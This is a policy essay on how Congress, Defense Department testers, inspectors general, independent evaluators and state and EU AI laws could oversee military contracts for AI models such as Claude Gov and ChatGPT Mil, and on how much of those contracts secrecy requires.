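People inside the department can see far more than most members of Congress. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions. Testing can reveal weaknesses that a sales demonstration would not. In early tests of the Maven Smart System, for example, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, the software's rate fell to 30%.

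The department cut this office roughly in half in 2025, and its 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons and military AI work against an enemy who adapts. The office would struggle to take on that much work with so little money, so the rule could become a formality unless Congress also restores the funding.

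Other parts of the department also test models, as they did with Claude. For the July 2025 agreements, a defense official said the department would assess the models' risks during the prototype work, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, thought a responsible deployment needed both the labs' test results and the government's own tests. He also wanted to know whether the labs had handed over their model weights, which would let officials examine a model much more closely. Anthropic told DefenseScoop it does not share its weights.

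Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue in *The Business of Military AI* that because many military AI systems are proprietary, the department itself may lack the data it needs to check them and monitor their performance. This is probably less of a problem for records of use on the department's own networks, which it can keep without the supplier's cooperation.

Legal review matters more when a contract allows "any lawful use". The department's lawyers review new weapons and advise commanders on particular operations. But a general-purpose model is not obviously a weapon, and lawyers cannot review every possible task in advance. A lawyer who approves a strike may never see the model's summary that brought the target to the commander's attention. Lawyers can also make a questionable use easier, as critics say happened with purchased location data.

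The department can investigate after something goes wrong, but it does not always publish its findings. As of July, it had not publicly completed its investigation of the Minab strike. Press reports suggested that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which would point to human failure more than AI error. Just Security noted that the administration had sharply reduced resources for assessing civilian harm.

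The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, has stronger powers. The office can examine classified records and subpoena contractors' documents, so it could compare a secret contract with logs of actual use. Its 2020 audit of how the department protected AI data found weak security controls at several offices and contractors. It is unclear whether the office has examined any of the agreements with the labs. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but has to tell Congress.

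### Independent evaluators and auditors

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. This is unusually good access to a private lab, but METR still would not see how an intelligence agency uses Claude Gov, because Anthropic's own employees cannot see that.

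If METR had access to Claude Gov's training data and test results before delivery, it could still measure how often the model refuses requests and check whether the extra training had made it less safe in other ways. It is unclear whether the arrangement covers Claude Gov, and some of the work would presumably require security clearances.

OpenAI described similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It is unclear whether any of the four may examine the models OpenAI supplies to the Defense Department.

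An outside evaluator might learn more from OpenAI's classified work than from Anthropic's, because OpenAI says it controls the safety stack. A cleared evaluator could test which requests the classifiers block and find out who receives the alerts. Even a short public summary of the results would be much better evidence than OpenAI's own description of the safeguards.

The auditors promised by the White House have less to do with government use. Six companies agreed in the September 2026 accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what they should check.

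Four of the six companies in the accord (OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX) also have agreements to put AI on the department's classified networks. The other four companies with such agreements are not part of the accord. An auditor of internal controls might ask who at OpenAI can approve a model that refuses fewer requests, or whether Google keeps a record when it loosens a filter for the government. Letting a private auditor examine how the military uses the customized models would be a much larger step.

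Government testing bodies are better placed to handle secrets. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests labs' models for national security risks, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Both mainly examine what a model could help malicious users do, such as carry out a cyberattack, rather than whether a government is obeying its contract. The Department of Energy's work with Claude shows that a government body can test a model in a top secret environment, but government testers answer to the same government that uses the model.

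### What AI safety laws cover

The EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private suppliers as well as public agencies. A version of Mistral's model built into a French military planning system would therefore normally be outside the act, though Mistral must follow the act when selling to a bank.

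The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If the French army gave its planning system to a civilian ministry, the act could apply to the new use. The act also covers police work, with some special rules, so a government cannot avoid it just by saying that a system concerns public safety. It is less clear how the act treats a general-purpose model that a lab retrains for one defense ministry, because the exclusion mentions AI systems, while the act sets separate duties for the models that power them. The developer would still have duties for the public version, but the documents it writes for that version might reveal little about the military one.

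States have less power over federal agencies than Congress does, so California regulates the developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state.

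A government version might count as substantially modified, but the law is weaker for military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lab does not have to treat a lawful military operation as a catastrophic risk, however many people it might kill. The limit is much the same as in an "any lawful use" contract. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect national security.

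In practice, the duty to report incidents is weaker for classified networks. Anthropic cannot report an incident on such a network unless someone tells the company about it. OpenAI may know more, but its employees could not simply send classified details to a state office.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Congress could override both laws. An attempt to do so failed shortly before the last defense act passed, and Basumallik and colleagues thought there could be another attempt with the next defense act.

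### System cards and risk policies

A system card is a lab's published account of how it tested a model before release. It can include how often the model refuses harmful requests and the results of the lab's safety tests. The public version's card is useful background for a government version, but the two models may differ in the behavior that the government asked the lab to change. If retraining doubled the share of military requests that the government version accepts, the public card would not show it.

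Anthropic announced Claude Gov without test results. The company's constitution for Claude covers its general-access models and states that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Readers therefore know that the public principles may not describe a military model, but the document does not explain how such a model differs.

As of October 2024, Anthropic's risk policy also allowed versions with fewer safeguards for "trusted users" if Anthropic could show that other controls, such as vetting users, monitoring and keeping logs, gave equivalent protection. This test is sensible for a government exception, but it would be hard to meet on a network where Anthropic cannot read the logs. The company could reasonably rely on the government's own vetting and monitoring, but it would then be trusting its customer to provide the protection.

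ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, so OpenAI's published tests of that model probably describe much of its behavior. But those tests would not show how OpenAI had adjusted the safeguards to support "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil.

Labs could publish a short supplement for each government version of a model without naming its users. It might give the refusal rate on a standard set of questions, list the safety tests the lab repeated after retraining, and state whether the lab can still update the classifiers.

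### How much secrecy is necessary

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed task description could reveal which intelligence problems an agency cannot solve, and a list of failed tests could show an enemy how to fool a model. Even a harmless-looking clause might help a foreign intelligence service if it names a network or a planned operation. The labs also have legitimate trade secrets, including how they train their models and build their classifiers.

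These reasons apply much less to the terms that matter most for oversight. A clause stating whether an agency may search purchased data on Americans does not reveal whom the agency is searching for. A foreign army would learn little from knowing that OpenAI, not the department, receives the classifiers' alerts. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract, but it could probably have released a sentence or two on who oversees what.

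When Shanahan ran the department's AI center, he used to discuss testing publicly. He told DefenseScoop that he would not share anything sensitive but thought he owed people an explanation of how the department tested its systems. Similarly, under the rule on autonomous weapons waivers, Congress gets an unclassified notice, with classified details in an annex. The department could describe its AI contracts in the same way.

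When it had a reason to, the department disclosed more sensitive information than the contract's rules on surveillance. In June 2026, its chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI that the government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", as quoted by Just Security.

The terms can stay secret from the public and still be shown to Congress, whose defense and intelligence committees routinely handle classified material. Members could read the full contracts in a secure room and question the officials who negotiated them. Yet Toh and Ayoub found that even basic facts about military AI are often hidden from Congress, including which systems the department is adopting and how safe they are.
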